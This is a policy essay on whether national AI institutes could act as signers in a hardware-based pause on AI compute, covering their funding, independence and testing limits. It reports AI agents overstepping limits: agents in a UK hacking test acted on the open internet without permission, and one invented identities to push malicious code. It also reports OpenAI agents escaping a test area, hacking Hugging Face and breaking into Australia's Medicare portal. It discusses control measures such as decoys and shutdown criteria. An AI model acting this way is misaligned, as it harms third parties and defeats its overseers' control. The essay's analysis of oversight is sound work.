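The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington published a detailed plan along these lines in August 2026, in response to a July letter. In the letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. IFP's plan would give the US centre at least $84 million a year. The centre would advise senior officials and companies directly, write guidelines on the risks, and help lead a consortium on verification technology. Other countries with national institutes would work together on guidelines and verification.

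IFP's version of pacing also needs finer control than a weekly signature offers. Careful analysis would identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks. If one crossed a threshold, policy would encourage companies to move people and chips from it to running existing models, building applications, or research that makes further automation safer. A device-independent signature cannot distinguish between these uses, so refusing to sign would stop all of them. IFP also asks policymakers to avoid "establishing a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused", and a worldwide off switch raises many concerns about misuse.

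If the institutes only measure, somebody else has to hold the keys, and the literature offers less on who that should be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question which existing international institutions could oversee and enforce a halt. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, leaves to future work what powers an international institution should have, how it should make core decisions and how nations should share power within it. Scher's single agency is one answer, but it brings back the concentration of power that a set of institutes was meant to avoid. Heads of government could sign themselves, but then the people with the strongest interest in winning an AI race would decide whether to stop it.

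Barten's remark that someone will need to answer the question is therefore also the first reply to this view. Whoever holds the keys will ask the institutes what their tests show, and if the decision usually follows the tests, the testers will come under pressure anyway. The American case suggests that a lack of formal power does little to protect an institute from this. The US centre cannot stop any model, yet two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

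As a middle course, governments could agree on the warning signs in advance. Barten's essay builds on such a scheme, the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended in 2024, which take effect once a frontier system shows a red-line capability. The institutes would report each week whether any of the agreed signs had appeared. Other bodies would then sign or refuse under a published rule, and any that signed despite a reported warning would have to explain why. This would keep the institutes out of the final decision, which might help them with companies. The temptation to influence their reports would remain, and the institutes would still have most of the influence over a halt, though another body would be blamed for it.

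### A government office cannot check governments

This view starts from Buterin's fear of military AI and of the exemptions governments write for their own forces. He cites the past half-century of biosecurity, in which he says militaries have been willing to do scary things and could easily make mistakes. In the same essay, he argues more broadly that when people give a central authority control to keep them safe, that authority is often itself a source of the risk. He gives the example of Covid, suggesting that virus research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, though this is disputed. He wants technology that protects people without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

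Buterin's essay does not mention the institutes or rule out government signers. He asks for only one signer without military ties, so he evidently expected that others might have them. Still, his premises are awkward for a government institute. If the dangerous system were a secret project of the institute's own army, the staff would probably never see it, and the law might put it outside their remit, as South Korea's Act does for systems used solely for defence. If they did find out, the director would have to act against a colleague of the minister who funds the institute, and refusing to sign would shut down the country's own military data centres along with everyone else's. Barten counts it as an advantage that the institutes are public and so independent of the companies, but being public also makes them dependent on governments, and a government that wants to lead in AI may want much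 the same thing as the companies.

Recent comments by American critics of political control over testing support this view. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would make policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which is led by the director of national intelligence and includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He thinks such appointments show that the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion, when officials should explain these decisions in public. Other countries would find it hard to believe a signer in that position, because they could not see the evidence behind its refusals or the reasons for its signatures. Others told the Associated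 Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is a fair point, since a signer that its own government ignores is unlikely to survive a year of refusals.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering safety thresholds to adopt AI faster may weaken the US against China, because adversaries could exploit unreliable systems in defence infrastructure. If so, a signer whose mandate is national security might see a pause as a loss for its country even when the pause would make its own army safer.

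The first reply comes from Buterin's design, in which signatures are device-independent. A minister who pressures an institute into signing still cannot get an exemption for particular chips. If one other signer refuses, the chips in that minister's military data centres stop too. No institute would have to check its own government, as long as at least one foreign institute was willing to. The British institute might never refuse over a British military project, but a Japanese or Singaporean one could.

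That reply assumes the foreign institute knows what is going on. Scholefield and colleagues report a warning from Marta Ziosi and colleagues that an institute may be able to run tests requiring deep access and security clearance only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, and conclude that institutes would need to recognise one another's results. Mutual recognition is sensible for ordinary commercial models, but for a military project the foreign signer would be relying on a report, if one existed, from the institute whose independence is in doubt. It might have to act on intelligence, leaks or visible incidents, which the institutes were not set up to assess.

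A signer outside government would be free of a minister's control but would still have the other problems. A university, a scientific academy or a private evaluator would still need companies or states to show it the evidence, and governments to require its public key in the chips. Many governments would balk at letting a body that voters can't hold to account shut down their data centres. Sceptics of government signers therefore have a stronger case for including at least one signer from outside the state than for excluding the institutes altogether. Buterin's condition also supports a mix of signers, although he asked only for independence from the military.

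### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how many needless halts a person would accept to prevent one catastrophe. Much of the rest depends on facts about the institutes.

Barten assumes that institute staff can develop their present testing skills enough to recognise, from the evidence they receive each week, when a halt is justified. If they can't, the case for giving them a key fails. The case for leaving the decision to others also weakens, because those others would rely on the same measurements.

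The sceptics assume that a government would soon fire a director who withheld a signature against its wishes, or close the institute. That assumption would be weaker, at least for a given country, if there were evidence that its institute had contradicted the government on something important and kept its staff and access.

Barten and his co-authors want the US and China in the treaty, but it is unclear who would sign for China. The TIME essay listed China among the countries with safety institutes. A few months later, Scholefield and colleagues wrote that China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together perform similar functions. Who signs for other countries affects both the fairness of a halt and how much of the world's compute it would reach.

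**Strength in numbers.** A group of signers can make up for its members' weaknesses only if those weaknesses differ. One institute may hold out when another gives way to its government, and an institute with good testers can compensate for one with poor technical staff. But three signatures would protect the world little better than one if the institutes use the same testing software, depend on the same few companies for access and need the goodwill of the same government, because they may all miss the same danger or all sign under the same pressure.

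## Whether the institutes can judge when chips should stop

Barten's case for the institutes depends on their skill as testers. A few have considerable skill, but they use it to answer narrower questions than the one a signer would face every Friday.

### Money and staff

The British institute appears to be the strongest. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge AI. If so, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada all spend less. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The American centre is closest to the leading developers, most of which are American, but has far less money than the British one.

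| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual money | £66 million (June 2026) | $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, plus about $5 million from a federal loan in 2026 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, besides policy and operations teams (June 2026) | Less than a third of the British total (July 2026) |
| Head | Interim director, formerly at the intelligence agency GCHQ | Acting director, who also runs NIST (November 2026) |
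| Tests | Over 30 models by October 2025 | Number unknown; internal testing continues |
| Publication | Still publishes findings | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |

The British budget and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute. The number of models comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Narayan (2025). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the American centre's yearly budget, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the loan and the staff comparison. Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American, while Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The two estimates differ mostly because Associated Press left out the loan.

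Money limits how much evidence an institute can check. By October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its own models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The American centre's $10 million would pay for 20 days of this, and the British budget for five or six months. An institute wouldn't have to repeat the whole search, but if it can't check a fair sample, it has to trust the company's summary.

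Talent is less of a problem for the American centre than its funding suggests. Transformer reports that the centre is widely credited with having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Keeping them is difficult. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that expert testers could easily earn more in private companies, and that he wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty". A bill before the committee that held the hearing would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks it should get closer to $100 million.

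Britain's security clearances could also make it harder to decide well about signing. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a slow, restrictive process that can keep experts who have not lived long in the UK from sharing what they know in classified settings. In a crisis, the person who best understands a test result may therefore be unable to join the meeting that decides whether to sign.

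### What the tests have shown

In 2026, the UK institute ran a fictional hacking challenge 122 times with AI agents built on seven frontier models. The agents had internet access, as the institute's standard procedure allowed. On 28 July, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

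Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its safety classifiers. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

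Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the average hides a good deal. If each model had an equal share of the runs, it had about 17. Mythos 5 would then have misbehaved in roughly half of its runs, and five models in none. Those five clean records prove little. The highest rate of misbehaviour that is still compatible with *n* clean runs, at the usual 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which for 17 runs comes to 16%. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs. A signer worried about rare disasters would need numbers of that order, and so far the published tests are much smaller.

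The institute also learned of the problem from its network monitoring, and the score on the hacking challenge might not have revealed it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Singapore's institute has started to address this gap in a post that accompanied the Network's July 2026 guidance. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the post is about how to build realistic environments and choose measures that cover both the outcome and the steps that led to it.

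Much of the institutes' other published work ranks models against each other. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison would help a signer plan, since it suggests that anyone will be able to download a model with an alarming skill about half a year after a closed model has it, but it doesn't establish what level of skill should cause alarm.

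The American centre's work on Chinese models has the same limit. It gives a ministry good reason to choose a different supplier, but little reason to switch off everyone's chips. In September 2025, the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

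The centre has since stopped publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the centre in June 2026 to stop while the government carried out an executive order. Testing continued inside the government.

Joint tests give some idea of how closely separate institutes would agree. In the Network's first trial, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They reported that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered safety in more languages and the behaviour of agents. Testing agents involves many more choices, which gives testers more room to disagree.

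### From one model's score to a worldwide halt

A test score justifies a halt only if four conditions hold. The score has to reflect what the model can do, and that ability has to be likely to cause great harm outside the laboratory, despite safeguards and defenders. Narrower remedies, such as withdrawing the model, have to be too weak or too slow, and a halt has to prevent enough of the harm to justify the disruption it causes. The institutes mostly work on the earlier conditions.

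A simple formula shows what is missing. Let *p* be the probability that an irreversible catastrophe begins in the coming week if the chips keep running, *r* the share of that risk that a refusal would remove, *H* the harm, and *C* the cost of a week without most of the world's industrial AI computing. A refusal is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as halting the chips for a week, and that refusing to sign would halve the risk. The signer should then refuse if the probability of catastrophe without a refusal exceeds one in 5,000. Tests of dangerous abilities give only weak evidence about that probability, because a model can be capable of causing a catastrophe and still be very unlikely to do so. They give almost no evidence about how much a refusal would reduce the risk or how much harm the catastrophe would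 do.

To estimate *r*, a signer has to know enough about chips and data centres to judge how many machines lack the component that checks signatures, whether a dangerous system could move to them, and whether the system would still work on the 1 to 10% of compute that remains. The AI Security Institute's examples of its research areas include cyberattacks, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, influence on people and the resilience of society, but not chips or data centres. The list isn't complete, so some staff may well know the subject. The institute also has experience as a large user of compute, with priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In Washington, the officials who restrict chip exports work in a different part of the Commerce Department from the centre. An American signer would have to bring the two groups together, and estimating *C* would also require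 economists.

The US government came closer than usual to a decision of this kind in 2026, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but the tests had little influence on the outcome, which emerged from a contest among the president's advisers and business leaders. Politics is part of the reason, but even officials who took the tests seriously would have had to weigh security against trade, customers and foreign rivals, and test scores cannot determine how to do that.

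### The missing trigger

Signers could avoid repeating this argument every week if governments agreed on a trigger in advance. Buterin's examples of warning signs, as Srugim reported them, come without numbers, and nobody can measure Barten's 0.002% a year. OpenAI has since offered a measurable quantity. In December 2026, thezvi's weekly AI newsletter reported in *AI #197* that the company had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that it could help the world pace AI development.

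Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word, or piece of a word, in a text of *N* such pieces, then its perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and steady improvement produces a smooth curve. Governments could base a rule on this curve, for example that they must slow down if perplexity falls by a certain amount within a year.

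A base model's perplexity has a serious weakness as a trigger for refusing to sign. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions or act as an agent, and much of the troubling behaviour of 2026 seems to have depended on the later stages. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its training had made it more persistent than many other models and better at working with other agents. Two systems built on the same base model would have the same base-model perplexity, even if only one of them broke into other companies' computers.

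A trigger based on tests would track the danger more closely, but it would need public data, which are scarce. When a member of Parliament asked which companies had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. That policy is reasonable for an adviser that depends on the companies' goodwill, but a signer that followed it would be asking the world to accept a halt without knowing which systems the signer had examined.

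### Fourteen Fridays in Australia

A small incident in Australia shows how much a weekly signer might miss. On 18 June 2026 (early on Friday 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

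OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the country's signals intelligence agency that evening. On Saturday 19 September, a member of the minister's staff texted to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". It had not, and the institute's general manager was in touch soon afterwards.

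Suppose that Australia's institute had been a signer and had signed every Friday, as in the ordinary week described earlier.

| Fridays in 2026 | Who knew, according to the documents | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 7 August | Possibly nobody | 8 |
| 14 August to 4 September | OpenAI | 4 |
| 11 and 18 September | OpenAI and a growing number of Australian officials | 2 |

So the institute would have signed 12 times before OpenAI told the government and twice more before the government told the institute. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. A rule requiring companies to tell the institute immediately could have prevented at most six of those 14 signatures. The other eight would have come before the company's own review is known to have found the breach. Jason Kwon,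 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, so the institute couldn't have counted on the victim to report it.

The institutes probably would not have refused to sign even if they had learned of the incident promptly. Services Australia rated it as low impact and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Stopping most of the world's AI computing over some unpublished statistics would have been absurd. The important fact for a signer is that an agent with a routine research task broke into a government system to finish it.

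An incident like this begins to look like a reason for concern only when it happens repeatedly, and the evidence of repetition was in OpenAI's files. The company eventually confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about broadly similar incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI's review of past tests goes back to November 2025. A signer would have needed a continuous feed of such records from every large developer, and staff able to spot the pattern.

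### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was much more serious and became public much sooner. By 26 May, models that OpenAI was testing had reached the open internet from a supposedly closed test area, and one of the company's teams noticed, as Metz and Stone report. That month, OpenAI's agents were already taking over Hugging Face user accounts and looking for weaknesses in the site, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

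Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives the later dates. An agent tried to break out around 9 July, and the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had hacked it, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI staff found clues in their own records on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies first spoke about it around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

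A refusal on Friday 10 July would have stopped the chips at midnight on Sunday, more than a day after the attack began. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, the agents needed hours for work that would take a skilled person about two weeks. To prevent the attack, a signer would have had to refuse by 3 July, based on signs that only OpenAI could see. There were six Fridays from the first sighting in May through 3 July. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these early signs could have prompted it to act sooner.

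By Friday 17 July, every signer could read Hugging Face's announcement. A signer didn't need to know which company's agent was responsible, because a missing signature stops all chips. But it did need to know whether the agent had escaped its owner or was being used by a criminal, and it couldn't tell that from the announcement. An institute that refused to sign on such evidence would have been right that control had been lost, but if it always did so, it would also refuse after many ordinary crimes as automated hacking becomes common.

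It is less clear when the institutes themselves knew. Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. OpenAI told Business Standard that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not mention the American centre. Koopman (2026), in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack*, reported on 22 July that the British government was looking into the incident. None of these accounts gives the date either institute learned of it. Australia's institute heard nine days after the company's email. UK AISI knew about its own agents' misbehaviour on the day its security team investigated. The institutes seem to learn fastest about incidents on their own computers, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened on a company's computers.

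Pre-deployment testing may not help much here. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model for internal use. Companies normally arrange outside tests when preparing a release, so an institute might not see such a model until long after it had begun to cause trouble, if at all. The institutes would need access to systems in training and internal use, but at present even pre-release access is voluntary.

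A signer that learned everything promptly could still have misread the facts. OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. In late September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*, it concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Under a trigger that mentions loss of control, those two readings could lead to opposite decisions. OpenAI had the best evidence and took about two months to move from the first reading to the second, while a signer gets a week.

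The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the gap in reporting in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the AI minister what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether he thinks they are adequate. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Any plan to give UK AISI a key would need good answers to both questions.

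### A record that would settle the question

The institutes could test whether they are fit to sign without holding a key. Governments would first publish a precise trigger, such as a stated number of unauthorised intrusions by agents within a month, or a stated result on an agreed test. Researchers would then assemble the evidence on past incidents week by week, so that the file for 17 July 2026 contained Hugging Face's announcement but nothing later. Staff at several institutes who didn't know the outcomes would judge each file separately and record whether they would have signed. The organisers would include many uneventful weeks, because testers who knew that every file contained an incident would expect danger in each one. They could then measure how often the institutes disagreed.

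The July attack is now too famous for a fair blind test, so most of the files would have to come from less familiar incidents, with names removed. The developers would have to hand over their records of those incidents.

Institutes could also practise in public. Every Friday, each would publish whether it would have signed and why, while the chips kept running either way. This would reveal missed weeks, slow clearances and pressure from ministers well before any of them could stop a hospital's computers. An institute would need about 300 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years, to show with 95% confidence that its false alarms occur in fewer than 1% of weeks. That is longer than the five years Buterin was planning for, but a shorter trial would still expose an institute that raises false alarms every few months.

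Neither exercise can fully measure the more dangerous error, failing to stop the chips when necessary. Because no AI catastrophe has happened, history can show how often an institute would have halted computing unnecessarily, but it contains no case in which a halt was clearly needed. The organisers would have to invent such cases, and the institutes' results would then depend partly on how realistic those cases were.

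## What changed when the institutes dropped "safety" from their names

An institute might change substantially over six years of proving itself in dry runs. Between February 2025 and October 2026, the British institute and the Network each changed names once and the American centre changed names twice, and none of the three now has "safety" in its name. These changes came after Buterin published his condition that one signer have no military ties. By October 2026, the British and American bodies both had formal partners in defence and intelligence.

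### From safety to security in London

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the AI Security Institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That narrowed the institute's remit, because in 2023 it had set out to "explore all the risks", including social harms, as the technology site eWeek noted.

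The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It also agreed to assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The press release gives no figures for budget or staff.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The press release leaves some room for doubt, because all its examples are things people do with AI. But ten days later, Kyle said in a written statement to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The same day, Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons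 science committee by citing weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

The institute's later work fits the statement to Parliament. In 2026 it still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, and in tests that summer it found agents acting without permission on the open internet. It stopped focusing on bias, but no signer would shut down AI chips worldwide because of bias.

### Standards and innovation in Washington

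The American institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the change on 29 May 2025, but five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he made it the centre's main subject. The statement introduced the centre's list of "demonstrable risks", which leaves out loss of control. The centre's testers would also look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and track the state of international competition. The department told the centre to coordinate its methods and tests with the Department of Defense, the Department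 of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, among others.

Lutnick's department also told the centre to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The second instruction would matter to a group of signers even if nobody ever refused to sign, because standards determine which test results count as dangerous. If the signers negotiated a common standard, the American signer would be under instructions to get its own version adopted.

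After the renaming, the budget stayed at $10 million a year and some of the work continued. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that the answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale built it with the centre under a partnership that they had announced in February 2025, about four months before the renaming, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use.

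### The Network turns to measurement

The Network took its present name at its San Diego meeting in December 2025. The UK government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its press release uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name. The founders' 2024 mission statement began with research on risks, while the 2025 release is about measuring what advanced systems can do. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "the foundation of progress", and the release links trust to adoption, jobs and growth.

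The Network announced no military or intelligence partner. Ten governments that disagree about regulation can all agree to measure things well, and the neutral word "measurement" may have helped keep them together. The focus on measurement also moves the Network further from a signer's job, because measuring a system doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result.

### The American centre in 2026

In May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of publishing it (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

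President Trump signed that order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not mention the centre, and it mentions the centre's parent, NIST, only as the channel through which the Commerce Secretary gives advice.

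The order also states that its section on frontier models creates no authority to require licences or permits for new models. A weekly signature on chips would be stricter than any such licence or permit.

The instruction to stop publishing assessments came days later. It seems to have had at least one exception. The centre's page on the NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. One entry is weak evidence, but if the exception is for Chinese models, the public can read the centre's findings about those models while its findings about American ones stay inside the government.

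The government's new testing framework is also secret. Officials finished it in August but had not published it by the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

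The second renaming followed an order Trump signed on 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". He hoped to improve the technology's public image, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the text of the order. The centre was using its present name by mid-October. Its mandate is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other visible edits replace references to one of NIST's laboratories with "NIST staff".

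British and American signers could interpret a treaty differently if it required them to refuse to sign when someone was about to build a superintelligence. For US federal agencies, "Super Intelligence" now covers everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence, which probably includes spam filters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that today's models are nowhere near what researchers mean by "superintelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress.

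Under its new name the centre did return to loss of control. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them. They concern "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. The agencies advise companies to restrict agents' network access, plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds, and decide in advance when to shut agents down. They also advise companies to start or resume a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk.

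The agencies also ask companies to report control incidents and near misses to the centre and to the NSA's AI security centre. A signer would have needed reports like these before the Hugging Face attack. Reporting is voluntary, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

### Did the new names protect the work?

On the favourable reading, ministers changed the names so that testing could continue. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties, industry and the public. Governments also spend money on security and listen to advice about it, so a security institute might be closer to the officials who can stop something.

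The British record supports much of this. The institute kept its research on models that escape control and gained access to defence and cyber specialists. By 2026 it had more money than any of its counterparts, though nobody can know what it would have received under the old name.

The American record gives less support to the idea. According to Axios, the institute narrowly avoided deep cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, earlier in 2025, when it still had "safety" in its name. The new name can't explain that escape, and it brought no increase in the yearly budget. When hacking by AI models became urgent in 2026, the government gave the main decisions to agencies that already did security work. Hindustan Times reported that a national-security memo that June discussed AI threats and the officials responsible for them but left out the centre. Some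 officials complained that the June order had created a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

The October guidance shows that the centre has recovered some influence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre developed the document with the security agencies as partners, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models. But the guidance is only voluntary advice to companies, and the NSA kept the power to classify models.

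### What other countries can believe

Critics think the new names tied the institutes to national advantage. In a July opinion piece, Carvao (2025) called the American renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The mandate supports this view, at least abroad, where the centre's job is to defend American technology.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected to an intelligence agency judging models against a secret standard. She accepted that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she found no requirement to give Congress an unclassified summary, and no way for the public to learn how officials had set the threshold or whether they applied it consistently. She expects this to weaken trust both in the US and abroad, and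 a signer would depend on that trust more than an adviser does.

The British institute has faced a milder version of the same criticism. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence. It worried that such systems have security holes that could endanger the country. The government described the partnership as a way to assess risks, so AI Now's reading was a prediction. An institute that ended up helping the armed forces adopt AI would find it awkward to declare the same models too dangerous to run.

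British ministers also had commercial hopes. The press release that renamed the institute also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for public services and economic growth, although the institute tests Anthropic's models. Kyle promised Parliament tests of models "wherever they come from" and research shared with allies, but the shared research offers nothing to other countries. Still, Britain mostly changed its institute's partners, while the US rewrote its institute's purpose. A foreign government that would accept the British institute as a signer might reasonably reject the American one.

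### Who could be the non-military signer?

The table applies Buterin's condition under two definitions of military affiliation. The loose one counts only command by a military or intelligence body, and the stricter one also counts standing partnerships and seats in the institute's governance.

| Body | Free of military or intelligence command? | Free of standing ties? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | No: defence laboratory, National Cyber Security Centre |
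| US centre | Formally yes | No: Defense Department, intelligence agencies, NSA |
| Japan's institute | Yes | No: Defense Ministry sits on the council above it |
| France's INESIA | Doubtful: the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps steer it | No |
| Singapore's institute | Yes | Possibly, depending on its university's defence contracts |
| South Korea's institute | Yes | Possibly, depending on its host laboratory's defence contracts |
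| Canada's and Australia's institutes | Yes, under civilian ministries | Unclear |
| European AI Office | Yes | Possibly, though the Commission also funds defence projects |

Kenya has no institute to assess. A stricter rule could exclude every body that answers to a government with an army. That would remove all the national institutes and leave the AI Office, though Singapore's university centre is a debatable case.

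The loose definition is easy to meet. Under it, the American centre, which writes guidance with the NSA, would count as the civilian safeguard in a scheme that Buterin designed to bind armies. The stricter definition is closer to his purpose, because a partner in the defence ministry can put pressure on an institute without giving it orders. But it excludes the two institutes that have worked most closely with frontier developers. The institutes that might qualify have less money, except perhaps the AI Office, whose main job is to enforce a law. South Korea's institute would also know little about its own army's systems, because the country's AI law exempts defence.

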